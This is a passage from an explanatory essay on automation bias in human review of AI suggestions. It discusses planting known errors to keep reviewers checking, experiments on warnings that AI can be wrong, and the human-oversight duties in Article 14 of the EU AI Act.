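Airport security services deal with a similar problem by testing their staff during ordinary work. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they spotted it. An employer could do the same with AI suggestions by slipping in some it knows are wrong. Errors would then be less rare, reviewers would find out what they had missed, and the employer could reward them for catching errors without relying on the AI's confidence.

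Suppose an AI makes 1,000 suggestions, ten of them wrong, and that, as before, a check takes 0.05 in effort and catches 80 percent of errors. For a reviewer with stakes of 2, checking is worth the effort only if more than about 3 percent of suggestions are wrong, so a calculating reviewer would not check these. If the employer adds 40 planted errors and rewards reviewers equally for catching planted and real ones, almost 5 percent of the suggestions are wrong and checking becomes worth the effort. The reviewer then catches eight of the ten real errors instead of none.

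However, the reviewer has to check 1,040 suggestions to catch those eight, which takes 52 units of effort, or 6.5 per real error. With stakes of 2 per error, checking would not be worth the effort. It is worthwhile only if a mistake harms other people, such as patients, more than three times as much as it harms the reviewer.

Planted errors would also show how well people are checking. If a reviewer misses 20 of 40, their true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 35 and 65 percent. But the planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers may learn to spot only the fakes. The software must remove every planted error before it can reach a patient or customer. People also flag more readily when errors are common, so planting errors would probably lead to more false corrections.

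Researchers have often planted errors in AI output, but usually to measure how many errors people miss rather than to help them catch more. Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment comes closest to testing whether planted errors can help. People in it fixed more of the hidden defects after seeing their early results, but everyone got this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A proper trial would plant errors for some reviewers and not for others, and compare how many of the AI's own mistakes each group caught.

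### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Of these designs, a warning takes the least time, because people can read it in a few seconds and then work as before. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments where the AI's errors were easy to check. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of invented tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always those with the same 60–40 mix of colours.

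In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 percent of those ten samples. The figure was 20 percent for people told that 80 percent of the AI's recommendations were correct, and 13 percent for those told that 20 percent were wrong. Neither message appeared to make people worse at classifying the samples the AI had labelled correctly.

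The gap between the two wordings was small enough to be chance, although the researchers recommend stressing the risk of error. Only the students who had read that 20 percent of the AI's labels were wrong did significantly better than those given no information, and only on the second half of the labels. The experiment therefore gives some reason to tell people how often an AI is wrong, but little reason to prefer one wording over the other.

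Students with no information followed the AI even though they expected it to make mistakes. On average, they guessed that 22 percent of its labels were wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 17 percent than either of the other groups' guesses. People can have a fairly good idea of how often an AI makes mistakes and still not notice a particular one.

A general warning that AI can be biased or mistaken also seemed to help in the second experiment, where it cut errors on the mislabelled samples from about 30 to 17 percent. But when the researchers repeated that experiment with 243 people, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. People got 32 percent of the mislabelled samples wrong with the warning and 35 percent wrong without it, while a group that worked without AI got 4 percent wrong. More than 80 percent of the people with AI said they had noticed errors in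 its labels.

The third experiment suggests that a warning may still protect people after they stop using AI. Once the researchers switched the AI off, people who had read the warning made the AI's typical mistake 15 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for AI users who had not read it and 6 percent for people who had never had AI. The warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had never had AI, but it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either.

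Warnings have had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a reminder to verify was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, but only on the logic questions. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) state the result of their randomised trial in its title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Disclaimers about exaggeration and bias also did not help people writing with AI.

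Training is a more thorough way to make people aware of the problem. Flawed advice still misled the trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, which NEJM Clinician presents as a sign of how vulnerable doctors may be to a "fluency trap". But every doctor in the trial was trained, so it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Skitka distinguished people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who look and discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues call these *weak* and *strong* automation bias. The distinction helps to explain why general warnings often disappoint. A warning might persuade people to look, but it gives those who have already looked no new reason to trust what they saw. It also applies equally to every suggestion, so, unlike the traffic lights in Qazi and colleagues' second trial, it doesn't show people which ones to check.

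### What European law asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on awareness. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system's output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. High-risk systems include many medical devices that use AI and software that screens job applicants, but not ordinary tools for drafting emails or suggesting code.

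Under the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, these duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Vicente and Matute note that such laws rely on human supervision without defining what makes it adequate. The other abilities that Article 14 lists may matter more than awareness, because a reviewer who can see the evidence and has time to read it can catch errors with or without a warning. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias. Telling overworked reviewers about the bias would not give them more time. If a company tried to meet the awareness requirement with a notice on the login screen, its staff would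 know about as much as the people who read the warning in the third Deusto experiment. On the samples that the AI mislabelled, those people made eight times as many errors as people who had no AI.
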